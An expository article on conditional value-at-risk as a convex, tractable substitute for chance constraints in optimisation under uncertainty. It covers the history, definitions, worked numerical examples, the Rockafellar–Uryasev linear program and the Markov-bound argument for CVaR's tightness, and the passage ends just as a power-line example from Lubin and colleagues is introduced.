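# Conditional value-at-risk as a convex substitute for chance constraints

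## Chance constraints, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk as the average loss over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%. A chance constraint limits how often a decision made under uncertainty may go wrong. For instance, a power company may want the cheapest production plan that has at most a 1% chance of falling short of peak demand. Finding the best decision under a chance constraint is usually hard, so people often replace the constraint with a limit on CVaR. Instead of requiring that a plan fail at most 5% of the time, they require that the worst 5% of outcomes be acceptable on average. This requirement is stricter, but in many problems it is much easier to optimise under because the decisions that meet it form a convex set, one with no gaps or dents.

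The chance constraint is the older idea. It came from work in the 1950s by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, who were planning the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. As Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), they first modelled the problem as a game against nature, but the "clairvoyant malevolence" of the opponent in such a game seemed a poor description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would make that impossible, and on several occasions it already had. They therefore needed a way to write down a policy that holds almost always. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, date the first such program to 1958, and Charnes and Cooper set out the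 approach in *Chance-Constrained Programming* in 1959. Miller and Wagner extended it in 1965 to several requirements that must hold together, and in 1971 András Prékopa found a broad class of problems in which the feasible decisions form a convex set.

CVaR originated in finance about four decades after the heating-oil work on chance constraints. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proposed it as a better target for optimisation than value-at-risk (VaR), a percentile of losses and the popular risk measure at the time. They acknowledged that operations researchers already had similar measures.

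### Definitions

Let x be the decision and ξ the random scenario. The margin g(x,ξ) is the amount by which x breaks the limit in scenario ξ, so a margin of zero or below means that the limit holds. A chance constraint with tail fraction ε requires

$$P\big(g(x,\xi) > 0\big) \le \varepsilon .$$

Risk-averse decision makers typically set ε to 0.05 or less (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021, *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*). When a decision must respect several limits, each limit can have its own constraint (individual chance constraints), or a single constraint can cap the probability of violating at least one of them (a joint chance constraint). The joint constraint fits the same formula if g is the largest of the separate margins.

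Value-at-risk is the smallest number that a random loss Z exceeds with probability at most ε:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(Z) = \min\{t : P(Z > t) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

A chance constraint is a statement about this number and nothing else. Suppose first that the constraint holds. Then t = 0 is one of the candidates in the definition, so the smallest candidate is at most 0. Now suppose instead that VaR is at most 0. The margin exceeds its own VaR with probability at most ε, and 0 is no lower than that VaR, so the margin exceeds 0 at most that often. Therefore

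$$P\big(g(x,\xi) > 0\big) \le \varepsilon \iff \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon\big(g(x,\xi)\big) \le 0 .$$

The second half of the argument holds only if the minimum exists, which makes VaR itself one of the candidates. The minimum exists because distribution functions are right-continuous, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

CVaR is the average loss over the worst ε fraction of outcomes. In terms of VaR,

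$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Z) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^\varepsilon \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du ,$$

and the CVaR constraint is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(g(x,\xi)) \le 0$. For a continuous distribution this is the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. It is never smaller than VaR, which is why the CVaR constraint guarantees the chance constraint.

### Twenty losses

Suppose a decision has 20 equally likely losses. The worst four are 40, 10, 8 and 6, the next is 5, and the remaining fifteen are smaller. The limit is 10, so the margin is the loss minus 10, and ε = 0.2.

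Only the loss of 40 exceeds the limit. Its probability is 5%, well below the 20% that the chance constraint allows, so the constraint holds. The VaR constraint also holds. Exactly four of the twenty losses exceed 5, and at least five exceed any lower threshold, so the VaR of the loss is 5 and the VaR of the margin is −5. The CVaR constraint fails because the worst four losses, which make up the worst fifth of outcomes, average (6 + 8 + 10 + 40)/4 = 16, which is 6 above the limit.

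If we replace 40 by 4,000, the violation probability is still 5%, VaR is still 5, and the chance constraint holds by the same margin, but CVaR jumps to 4,024/4 = 1,006. Rockafellar and Uryasev regard VaR's insensitivity to the size of extreme losses as a very serious shortcoming. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) are less critical in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. They argue that a measure that ignores the far tail can be the better choice when the model of that tail is poor, since there is then little reason to trust a figure like 4,000.

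CVaR averages exactly the worst ε of the probability, splitting a scenario if ε falls inside it. With discrete data, this can differ from the average of all losses at or above VaR, which here would include the 5 and give 69/5 = 13.8. With ε = 0.225, the tail holds four and a half scenarios, so the 5 counts at half weight and CVaR is 66.5/4.5, or about 14.8. Rockafellar and Uryasev defined CVaR this way in 2002 because cruder averages lose its good mathematical properties when losses are discrete. Names such as "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" sometimes refer to the cruder averages and sometimes to CVaR itself.

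The notation for the level is more confusing than the names. The letter α has at least four meanings in the standard papers. Charnes and colleagues use it for the probability with which the constraint must hold. Nemirovski and Shapiro's *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006), which made CVaR a standard tool for chance constraints, uses it for the allowed probability of violation. Rockafellar and Uryasev used α for the loss threshold in 1999, with β as the confidence level, and then used α for the confidence level in 2002. So "CVaR at 0.95" in one paper can be "CVaR at 0.05" in another. Within a single paper, Sarykalin and colleagues define α as the confidence level, then print an integral for expected shortfall that makes sense only if α is the tail fraction. With ε as the tail fraction, a smaller ε always means a stricter rule, and a confidence level of 0.95 is ε =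 0.05.

### Why the feasible set can break apart

A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. In a minimisation problem where the objective and the feasible set are both convex, every local minimum is also a global one, so an algorithm that keeps improving its decision until no nearby decision is better has found an optimal one. Without convexity, it may stop at a decision far worse than the best one.

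Three equally likely scenarios are enough to make a chance constraint non-convex. Suppose the first requires x ≤ 1, the second requires x ≥ 2, and any x satisfies the third. With ε = 1/3, a decision may fail in at most one scenario. Every x up to 1 fails only the second scenario, and every x from 2 upwards fails only the first, so all of these are feasible. Any x strictly between 1 and 2 fails both, which gives a violation probability of 2/3. The feasible set is therefore two separate rays. An algorithm that starts on the left ray and takes small steps through feasible points can't reach the right one, even if the best decision is there.

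The margins x − 1 and 2 − x are affine in x, and the third can be a constant −1, so all three are convex. The nonconvexity comes from VaR, which at ε = 1/3 equals the second largest margin. That is 0 at x = 1, rises to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and returns to 0 at x = 2, whereas a convex function would have to stay at or below 0 in between. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* (2007) states more generally that even if the margin is convex in the decision for almost every scenario, the feasible set may be neither convex nor connected.

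A chance constraint can have a nonconvex feasible set even when its scenarios do not impose contradictory requirements. In an example from Küçükyavuz and Jiang, two quantities, 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, must both cover random demands with joint probability at least 0.6. From the example's nine scenarios, one can calculate that the decision (0.55, 0.35) succeeds with probability 0.66 and (0.5, 0.5) with probability 0.70, but their midpoint, (0.525, 0.425), succeeds with probability only 0.46. Each of the two original decisions covers a high value of one demand and a lower value of the other. The midpoint covers neither high value, so it fails in the scenarios where either occurs.

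This picture also suggests why chance constraints are hard to compute with. With finitely many scenarios, a chance constraint lets the decision maker choose which scenarios to let fail. With 20 equally likely scenarios and ε = 0.2, there are 4,845 ways to choose the four failures. With 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.05, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the fifty. Good software attaches a yes-or-no variable to each scenario and prunes the search rather than trying every combination, and Küçükyavuz and Jiang survey progress on such methods. In general, however, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Geng and Xie cite a further result that rules out even a guaranteed constant-factor approximation in polynomial time, unless P = NP. The hardness results in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise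 Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) apply even to a problem as simple as minimising a sum of non-negative quantities, each of which must cover its own random demand.

### Cases that are convex anyway

The best-known exception is a single linear inequality with normally distributed coefficients. Let the requirement be $a^\top x \le b$, where a is normal with mean $\bar a$ and covariance matrix Σ. The margin $a^\top x - b$ is then normal too, with mean $\bar a^\top x - b$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}$. Its VaR is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, so the chance constraint becomes

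$$\bar a^\top x + \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x} \le b ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At ε = 0.05 the multiplier is about 1.645. The standard deviation is a convex function of x, so the whole left side is convex as long as the multiplier isn't negative, that is, for ε ≤ 1/2. Geng and Xie trace the result to Kataoka in 1963. Stanford's *Chance constrained optimization*, a set of course slides, applies it to a portfolio of ten assets. Without a limit on the chance of losing money, the best expected return is 10.66% and the portfolio loses money 20.3% of the time. A 5% cap on that chance brings the expected return down to 7.51%.

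Joint constraints are harder to handle. Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) treats the case where only the right-hand sides of the inequalities are random. The joint probability is often not a concave function of the decision, but for an important class of problems its logarithm is. Requiring the probability to be at least 1 − ε is equivalent to requiring its logarithm to be at least log(1 − ε), so the constraint defines a convex set for these problems. They found that concavity fails when the coefficients are random and jointly normal, so the normal formula for one inequality doesn't carry over to several.

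Miller and Wagner's positive result assumed independent right-hand sides. Prékopa removed this assumption in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function; the multivariate normal is the main example, and the uniform distribution on a convex set is another. Suppose that ξ has such a density and that the pairs (x, ξ) for which the limit holds form a convex set. The probability that the limit holds at x is the integral of the density over the values of ξ for which it holds. Integration of this kind preserves log-concavity, so the probability is log-concave in x and the feasible set is convex for every ε.

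The condition on pairs requires convexity in the decision x and the randomness ξ together, which is much stronger than convexity in x for each fixed ξ. A product such as ξx violates it when both factors vary. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* calls the assumption rather strong in practice. Researchers have kept looking for weaker conditions, and *On the Convexity of Level-sets of Probability Functions* (2021) still studies when the feasible set is convex.

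### Computing the probability

Even a convex chance constraint may be intractable, because checking it requires computing a probability, which for a general distribution is an integral over as many dimensions as ξ has. Nemirovski and Shapiro give the example of the inequality $a^\top x \le b$, now with a uniform on a box and b fixed. The feasible set is convex for ε below 1/2, but by a theorem of Khachiyan no algorithm can compute the probability to high accuracy in polynomial time unless P = NP. They call the combination of a convex set and a computable probability a "rare commodity". Geng and Xie know of only one case that has both, the single inequality with normally distributed coefficients.

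The usual way to avoid computing the integral is to draw scenarios at random and count the failures. This works well for moderate ε but badly for small ε. At ε = 0.0001, a decision exactly at the limit fails on average once in 10,000 draws, so a reliable count takes many times that number, and an optimiser has to repeat the simulation for each decision it considers. The model may also not be accurate enough to justify such precision. The Stanford slides call a required probability of 0.999 "meaningless" for anyone who isn't sure about the tails of the distribution.

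CVaR does nothing by itself about the integral, since an average over the tail is also an expectation that someone has to compute or estimate. Its contribution is to the shape of the feasible set. If the margin is convex in x for every scenario, then CVaR is convex in x too, whatever the distribution, a fact that follows from a formula expressing CVaR as the result of a minimisation. The joint condition on x and ξ is no longer necessary. (The decisions themselves must still range over a convex set, and *Chance-Constrained Set Multicover Problem* (2024) notes that the advantage disappears when they are discrete.)

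In the three-scenario example, the worst third is a single scenario, so CVaR is the largest margin, the greater of x − 1 and 2 − x. This function is convex, with a V-shaped graph. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 1.5, so no decision satisfies the CVaR constraint, although the chance constraint allows two rays of decisions.

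## Computing CVaR by minimisation

Averaging the worst ε of outcomes seems to require VaR first, since one has to know where the tail begins. For a fixed decision this only takes sorting. But an optimiser keeps changing the decision, and every change can reorder the losses and move the start of the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula in 1999 that avoids the problem. For a random loss L,

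$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L) = \min_{t}\ \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,E\big[(L-t)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(L-t)_+$ is the excess of L over the threshold t, or zero if there is no excess. VaR does not appear on the right-hand side. Let F(t) stand for the expression in braces.

Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, explains the formula by treating t as money that a firm sets aside now against an uncertain future cost. Each dollar of cost that the reserve doesn't cover counts as 1/ε dollars, or five dollars at ε = 0.2. CVaR is the lowest possible total of the reserve and the expected uncovered cost, weighted in this way. Royset compares two costs, one uniform between −1.5 and 1 and the other uniform between −8 and 2, where a negative cost is income. The expected positive part is 0.2 for both, so with no reserve each has a total of 5 × 0.2 = 1. Setting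 aside 0.5 against the first cost reduces the expected uncovered amount to 0.05 and the total to 0.5 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.75. For the second cost, the total is at least 1 whatever the reserve. The first cost is therefore less risky by CVaR at ε = 0.2, even though the second brings in much more money on average.

### Why the best threshold is VaR

Suppose we raise t by a small amount δ. The first term of F rises by δ. In every outcome where the loss is above t, the excess falls by δ, so the second term falls by δ times P(L > t)/ε. The slope of F is therefore

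$$F'(t) = 1 - \frac{P(L>t)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The slope of F is negative when P(L > t) > ε and positive when P(L > t) < ε, so F is minimised where P(L > t) = ε. The smallest such t is VaR. Since P(L > t) never increases as t rises, the slope never decreases, which makes F convex in t.

The minimum value is the tail average, CVaR. At t = VaR, the expected excess is the expected loss counted only over outcomes above t, minus tε. Dividing by ε and adding t cancels the terms in t and leaves that expected loss divided by ε, the probability of those outcomes, which is CVaR.

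Quantiles were already known to minimise a function of this kind. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, trace this result to textbook exercises from 1967 and 1972, and statisticians fit quantile regressions by minimising the same function. Rockafellar and Uryasev's contribution was to use the function's minimum value as well as the point where it occurs.

The earlier example illustrates the formula. It had twenty losses, the worst of which were 40, 10, 8, 6 and 5, and ε = 0.2. Each loss has probability 1/20, so dividing the expected excess by ε is the same as dividing the total excess by 4.

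| t | Losses above t | Total excess | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 44 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 40 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 34 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Just below t = 5, five losses exceed t and the slope is 1 − 5/4 = −1/4. Between 5 and 6, exactly four losses exceed t and the function is flat. Above 6 it increases. The minimum is therefore 16, the same CVaR found earlier by averaging, and every t from 5 to 6 attains it. The VaR is 5, the smallest of these minimisers.

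The right end matters too, because VaR moves there as soon as ε drops below 0.2. When ε falls from 0.2 to 0.199, VaR rises by a fifth to 6, while CVaR rises only from 16 to about 16.05. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this instability of VaR "distressing" in a measure used to manage very large sums of money. They proved in 2002 that CVaR always changes continuously with the level.

### Losses with jumps

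The 1999 proof assumed that the loss distribution has no jumps. A jump, or atom, is a single loss value with positive probability, and in a finite set of scenarios every loss is one. The 2002 paper removed the assumption by taking the slope of F separately on each side of t. To the right, the slope is 1 − P(L > t)/ε as before. To the left, it is 1 − P(L ≥ t)/ε. A threshold is a minimiser if the left slope is at most zero and the right slope at least zero, which means

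$$P(L>t)\ \le\ \varepsilon\ \le\ P(L\ge t).$$

The smallest such t is again VaR, and the minimum is again CVaR.

When the loss distribution has an atom at VaR, the common description of CVaR as "the mean loss above VaR" is ambiguous, because it could include or exclude losses equal to VaR. In the twenty-loss example with ε = 0.225, losses strictly above VaR make up 20% of the probability and losses at or above it make up 25%, so neither group is the worst 22.5%.

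CVaR corrects this by counting only part of the atom's probability, which is why the loss of 5 had half weight in the earlier calculation. The minimisation formula does this without a special rule. The slope of F is negative just to the left of 5 and positive just to the right, so F is minimised at 5, and F(5) = 5 + 44/4.5 ≈ 14.8, which matches the earlier result.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, reach the same quantity from the other direction. They start with all losses at or above VaR and subtract the surplus probability:

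$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(E\big[L\,\mathbf 1_{\{L\ge \mathrm{VaR}\}}\big]-\mathrm{VaR}\,\big(P(L\ge \mathrm{VaR})-\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals one when the loss is at or above VaR and zero otherwise. For the twenty losses, this is (3.45 − 5 × 0.025)/0.225, which is again 14.8. They prefer the name "expected shortfall" because the word "conditional" suggests an ordinary conditional mean, which CVaR generally is not.

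The difference between CVaR and the cruder averages determines whether the measure is convex. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose that each loses 100 with probability 3% and nothing otherwise, and that ε = 0.05. The VaR of a single bond is 0, so "losses at or above VaR" includes every outcome, and their mean is only 3. A mixture with half the money in each bond loses 50 with probability 6%, so its VaR and its mean loss at or above VaR are both 50. By this measure, diversifying raises the risk from 3 to 50, whereas a convex measure would give the mixture at most 3. The mean of losses strictly above VaR also fails, because the mixture has no such losses and the mean is undefined. CVaR falls from 60 for each bond alone (3% of the probability at a loss of 100, and 2% at zero) to 50 for the mixture.

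If the worst scenario alone has probability greater than ε, the whole tail lies inside it, so CVaR and VaR both equal the maximum loss. For example, with 50 equally likely scenarios and ε = 0.01, a CVaR constraint is a worst-case constraint on those 50 scenarios.

### Choosing the decision and the threshold together

So far the decision has been fixed. Let the loss now be L(x,ξ), with x to be chosen from a convex set, and write

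$$F(x,t)=t+\frac1\varepsilon E\big[(L(x,\xi)-t)_+\big].$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev's second theorem shows that minimising CVaR over x gives the same answer as minimising F over x and t together. This follows directly from the formula, because one can minimise over t for each x and then over x. The theorem also establishes that F is jointly convex in x and t if the loss is convex in x for every scenario.

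The proof of the second part starts with a single scenario, where L(x,ξ) − t is convex in the pair (x,t) because subtracting t adds only a linear term. Taking the positive part preserves convexity because that function is convex and nondecreasing. Averaging over scenarios also preserves it, so F is jointly convex. Minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a convex function of the other, so CVaR is convex in x. The discussion of feasible sets relied on this result, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean loss.

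The same argument doesn't make VaR convex. Rockafellar and Uryasev explain that the optimal value of a problem usually responds to changes in its data much more smoothly than the optimal solution does. CVaR is the minimum value of F over t, while VaR is a value of t that attains this minimum. The difference appeared in the three-scenario example, where CVaR had a V-shaped graph while VaR rose and then fell back.

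The formula is even more convenient for a constraint, because CVaR is at most c exactly when some threshold t satisfies F(x,t) ≤ c. An optimiser can therefore treat t as one more decision variable and doesn't have to find the minimising t, since any t that satisfies the inequality is enough. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, extended the 1999 method from objectives to constraints in this way. Their 2002 paper allows several limits at once, such as one on the worst 10% of outcomes and another on the worst 1%, each with its own threshold.

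The t that the optimiser returns is not always VaR. When the optimiser minimises CVaR, t equals VaR if the minimising t is unique. If the objective is flat at its minimum, t may be any point on the flat stretch. Rockafellar and Uryasev suggest taking the largest scenario loss no greater than t as VaR. In the twenty-loss example, this correctly turns 5.4 into 5, but if the optimiser stops at exactly 6, the rule gives 6 instead of 5. Sorting the losses at the final decision gives the correct VaR. When CVaR appears only in a constraint with slack, t need not be near VaR.

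### The linear program

Suppose there are N equally likely scenarios ξ₁, …, ξ_N, which usually come from historical data or simulation. The expectation becomes an average, but the positive part still puts a kink in the function for each scenario. An auxiliary variable $u_k$ for each scenario removes the kinks. To minimise a cost f(x) subject to a CVaR limit c, one solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x,\,t,\,u}\quad & f(x)\\
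\text{subject to}\quad & t+\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}u_k\le c,\\
& u_k\ge L(x,\xi_k)-t,\qquad k=1,\dots,N,\\
& u_k\ge 0,\qquad\qquad\qquad\ \ k=1,\dots,N,
\end{aligned}
$$

along with any other constraints on x. The last two lines force $u_k$ to be at least the excess in scenario k. It may be larger, but that only makes the first inequality harder to satisfy, so the program allows exactly the decisions whose CVaR is at most c. For a constraint on the margin g, the limit c is 0.

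The CVaR constraint adds N + 1 variables and 2N + 1 inequalities, N of which only require a variable to be non-negative. If the cost, the losses and the other constraints are linear in x, the problem is a linear program, for which fast and reliable software exists. Losses that are convex but not linear give a convex program of the same size. If the scenarios have unequal probabilities, the probability $p_k$ of scenario k replaces 1/N. To minimise CVaR itself, one moves the left side of the first inequality into the objective and drops the limit, leaving 2N inequalities. The method does not assume a normal distribution or any other particular distribution.

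When εN is a whole number, CVaR is the largest average loss over any group of εN scenarios. With 20 scenarios and ε = 0.2, the CVaR limit therefore requires the losses in each of the 4,845 possible groups of four to average at most c. The chance constraint requires only that at least one group of four contains every scenario that fails. The CVaR limit therefore gives an intersection of convex sets, which is always convex, while the chance constraint gives a union, which may not be. The auxiliary variables reduce the 4,845 CVaR conditions to 41 inequalities. With 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.05, they reduce about 10⁸⁵ conditions to 2,001 inequalities.

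### The three-asset test

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method in 1999 on a problem whose exact answer they could calculate separately. An investor divides money among the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and a portfolio of small-company stocks, and requires an expected return of at least 1.1% a month. The monthly returns are jointly normal. For a normal loss, VaR and CVaR each equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Because the return requirement binds at the optimum, it fixes the mean, so the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest CVaR (and, for ε up to 0.5, the lowest VaR). Ordinary quadratic programming finds that portfolio: 45.2% in the S&P 500, 11.6% in bonds and 43.2% in small companies. Its exact risk figures, as percentages of the amount invested, are as follows.

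| ε | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.78% | 9.70% |
| 0.05 | 9.02% | 11.59% |
| 0.01 | 13.21% | 15.30% |

They then approximated the exact solution by solving the linear program on samples of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 return scenarios. With ordinary pseudo-random sampling, the largest CVaR error was 5.1% of the true value, with 1,000 scenarios at ε = 0.01, and the largest VaR error was 4.5%. With 20,000 scenarios, the CVaR errors were between 0.2% and 1.1%, and the VaR errors between 0.5% and 2.3%. The error did not always fall as the sample grew. At ε = 0.10, the CVaR error was 1.3% with 5,000 scenarios and 2.0% with 10,000. They describe convergence as "slow at best" and suspect sampling error, which needs separate treatment when a constraint is based on data.

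They also tried a Sobol sequence, a deterministic set of points that covers the space more evenly than random draws. It did worse in the hardest case, with a CVaR error of 8.2% for 1,000 points at ε = 0.01, but with 10,000 or more points every VaR and CVaR error was below 0.6%. The slowest run in the whole test took a minute and a half on a 300 MHz Pentium II.

The portfolios varied much more than the risk estimates. With 5,000 pseudo-random samples at ε = 0.01, the program put 63.9% in the S&P 500 instead of 45.2%, and only 4.4% in bonds. The published means and covariances give this portfolio a true CVaR of about 15.37%, against 15.30% for the best one. The error did little harm because risk changes little near the optimum in this problem. Rockafellar and Uryasev also noticed this low sensitivity.

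A test with normal returns checks the computation but can't show any benefit from using CVaR, since minimising variance gives the same portfolio. Their second example is more informative on that point. It concerns a portfolio of Japanese shares and options whose losses fit a normal distribution poorly, with 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.05. Adjusting the best single position cut CVaR by 82%, and adjusting four positions together cut it by 98%. Here they didn't use the linear program. They minimised F directly with an algorithm that tolerates kinks, which needs no auxiliary variables, so the problem stays the same size however many scenarios there are. (Methods that train policies under a CVaR constraint also work on F directly, for much the same reason.)

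### Very many scenarios

The linear program grows in proportion to N, but small tail fractions need large samples, so it can still become too large to solve in a reasonable time. In *An Operator Splitting Method for Large-Scale CVaR-Constrained Quadratic Programs*, Luxenberg, Pérez-Piñeiro and colleagues (2025) tested two general-purpose solvers on portfolios of 2,000 assets with a quadratic objective, allowing two hours per problem on a machine with 32 virtual processors. Clarabel failed to finish with 100,000 scenarios or more, and Mosek with a million or more. Their method solved the million-scenario problem in under 26 minutes.

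Their method drops the auxiliary variables and alternates between two easier tasks: solving a system of linear equations for the decision, and finding the nearest list to a given list of scenario losses that satisfies the CVaR limit. For the second task, the algorithm sorts the losses and lowers the largest εN by equal amounts until either the limit holds or the smallest of them ties with the next loss down. In the twenty-loss example, lowering the top four by 1 produces the first tie, between the 6 and the 5. The two tied losses then fall together at half the speed of the three above them, because only one of the pair counts towards the worst four. Further ties change the speeds again. Apart from the sorting, each step takes a fixed amount of work, and the algorithm handles ten million losses in about two seconds.

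The method reaches moderate accuracy quickly but high accuracy more slowly. Luxenberg and colleagues ran their timings with a relative tolerance of 0.001. When they tightened the tolerances to 0.000001, the objective values agreed with those of the general solvers to about four significant figures.

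## Replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR constraint

With CVaR in a form that a solver can handle, the substitution takes one line. In place of the chance constraint, one requires

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(g(x,\xi)\big)\le 0 .$$

The replacement is safe, meaning that every decision that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint, because CVaR is never below VaR. A direct proof is just as short and leads to a more general method.

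By the minimisation formula, the CVaR constraint holds exactly when some threshold t satisfies $t+E[(g-t)_+]/\varepsilon\le 0$. The expected excess is never negative, so t can't be positive. Writing s = −t and rearranging gives

$$E\big[(g+s)_+\big]\le \varepsilon s ,\qquad s\ge 0 .$$

If s is positive, $(g+s)_+$ is greater than s in every scenario that breaks the limit, because g is positive there, and at least zero in every other scenario. The left side is therefore at least s times the violation probability, and dividing by s gives $P(g>0)\le\varepsilon$. If s is zero, the inequality reduces to $E[g_+]=0$, so the limit holds with probability one.

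The proof also shows that the violation probability is strictly below ε, because a violating scenario contributes s plus the size of the violation. A decision that satisfies the CVaR constraint therefore always leaves some of its risk budget unused, and how much depends on the distribution.

### A convex bound on the violation indicator

The main step of the proof is Markov's inequality, which uses the average of a non-negative quantity to bound the probability that the quantity is large. In *Event Constrained Programming*, Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025) describe the CVaR approximation as equivalent to a Markov bound. Nemirovski and Shapiro reached the same constraint by searching a family of such bounds for the best one.

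The violation probability is the expected value of an indicator, which equals 1 when g > 0 and 0 otherwise. The indicator jumps at zero, so it isn't convex, but we can bound it from above with a generating function ψ. This is a convex, non-negative, nondecreasing function with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for every positive z. Since ψ is never below the indicator, $P(g>0)\le E[\psi(g)]$.

Dividing the margin by a positive number s doesn't change its sign, so the same bound holds at every scale:

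$$P(g>0)\le E\big[\psi(g/s)\big]\qquad\text{for every } s>0 .$$

If the right side is at most ε for even one value of s, the chance constraint holds.

The scale makes a large difference. Take $\psi(z)=[1+z]_+$, the hinge function, which equals 1 + z when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A scenario exactly at the limit then counts as 1, a violation of size s counts as 2, and a scenario with at least s to spare counts as nothing. In the twenty-loss example with the limit set at 17, the margins are 23, −7, −9, −11, −12 and fifteen smaller values. At s = 7 only the violating scenario counts, but it counts as 30/7, which bounds the violation probability by 21.4%. That is no use at ε = 0.2. At s = 11 the violation counts as 34/11, and two scenarios inside the limit add 4/11 and 2/11. The bound is now 18.2%, which is enough. (The true probability is 5%.)

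The optimiser should therefore choose s along with x, and for this the condition has to be convex in both together. As it stands, it isn't. For a scenario with margin −1, the hinge term $[1-1/s]_+$ is zero up to s = 1 and then climbs towards 1 ever more slowly, which is not the shape of a convex function. Multiplying by s turns the term into $(s-1)_+$, which is convex. The same trick works for every generating function. If ψ is convex, then $s\,\psi(y/s)$ is jointly convex in y and s. Because ψ is also nondecreasing, the function stays convex when a convex margin g(x,ξ) takes the place of y, and averaging over scenarios preserves convexity. The condition becomes

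$$\inf_{s>0}\Big\{\, s\,E\big[\psi\big(g(x,\xi)/s\big)\big]-s\,\varepsilon \Big\}\le 0 .$$

The bound guarantees the chance constraint if the expression in braces is zero or less at some positive s, but an infimum of zero might not be attained. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that the chance constraint still follows. If violations have positive probability, the expression stays above some positive number as s shrinks to zero and grows without limit as s increases, so an infimum of zero or less must be attained at some positive s. If violations have probability zero, the chance constraint already holds.

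### Why the hinge is the best choice

A lower ψ gives a smaller bound, so the best generating function is the lowest one. Let a be the slope of ψ just to the right of zero. If a is zero, convexity keeps ψ at 1 or above everywhere, and the bound on the probability is never less than 1. So take a to be positive. A convex function lies above its tangent lines, which gives ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, and ψ is also non-negative. Together these mean

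$$\psi(z)\ \ge\ [1+az]_+ .$$

The right side is also a generating function, so it gives a bound at least as good as that of ψ. The factor a only rescales the margin, which the choice of s already allows. The plain hinge $[1+z]_+$ therefore gives a bound at least as good as that of any other generating function. For example, the exponential $e^z$ has slope 1 at zero and lies above $[1+z]_+$, while the squared hinge $[1+z]_+^2$ has slope 2 and lies above $[1+2z]_+$.

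For the hinge, $s[1+g/s]_+$ is just $(g+s)_+$, and the condition becomes

$$\inf_{s>0}\big\{E[(g+s)_+]-\varepsilon s\big\}\le 0 .$$

Dividing by ε and writing t = −s turns this into the minimisation formula for CVaR, so the best constraint in the family is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(g)\le 0$. Restricting s to positive values makes no difference, because a negative s makes the expression in braces positive. The minimising threshold in the CVaR formula is VaR, so the best scale s is −VaR, which is the slack the decision leaves in the chance constraint. In the example with the limit at 17, VaR is −12 and the slack is 12.

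### What "tightest" means

This result is the source of the frequent claim that CVaR is the tightest convex approximation of a chance constraint. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* correctly limits the claim to approximations that bound the indicator function from above with a convex function. The feasible set of the CVaR constraint need not be the largest convex set of decisions that satisfy the chance constraint, or even close to it.

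The three-scenario example (x ≤ 1, x ≥ 2 and a limit that always holds, with ε = 1/3) shows the difference. No decision there satisfies the CVaR constraint, so its feasible set is empty. Yet the rays x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 are both convex, and the chance constraint holds everywhere on each, so either ray is a larger convex safe approximation. There is no largest convex safe set here, because no convex safe set contains both rays.

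One might suspect that an example with three scenarios and an empty set is a freak. Lubin, Bienstock and Vielma (2016), in *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions*, found the same thing in a smooth problem, motivated by limits on the flow through power lines. With ξ₁ and ξ₂ independent standard normal variables, the constraint is

$$P\big((x\xi_1)^2+(y\xi_2)^2\le 1\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

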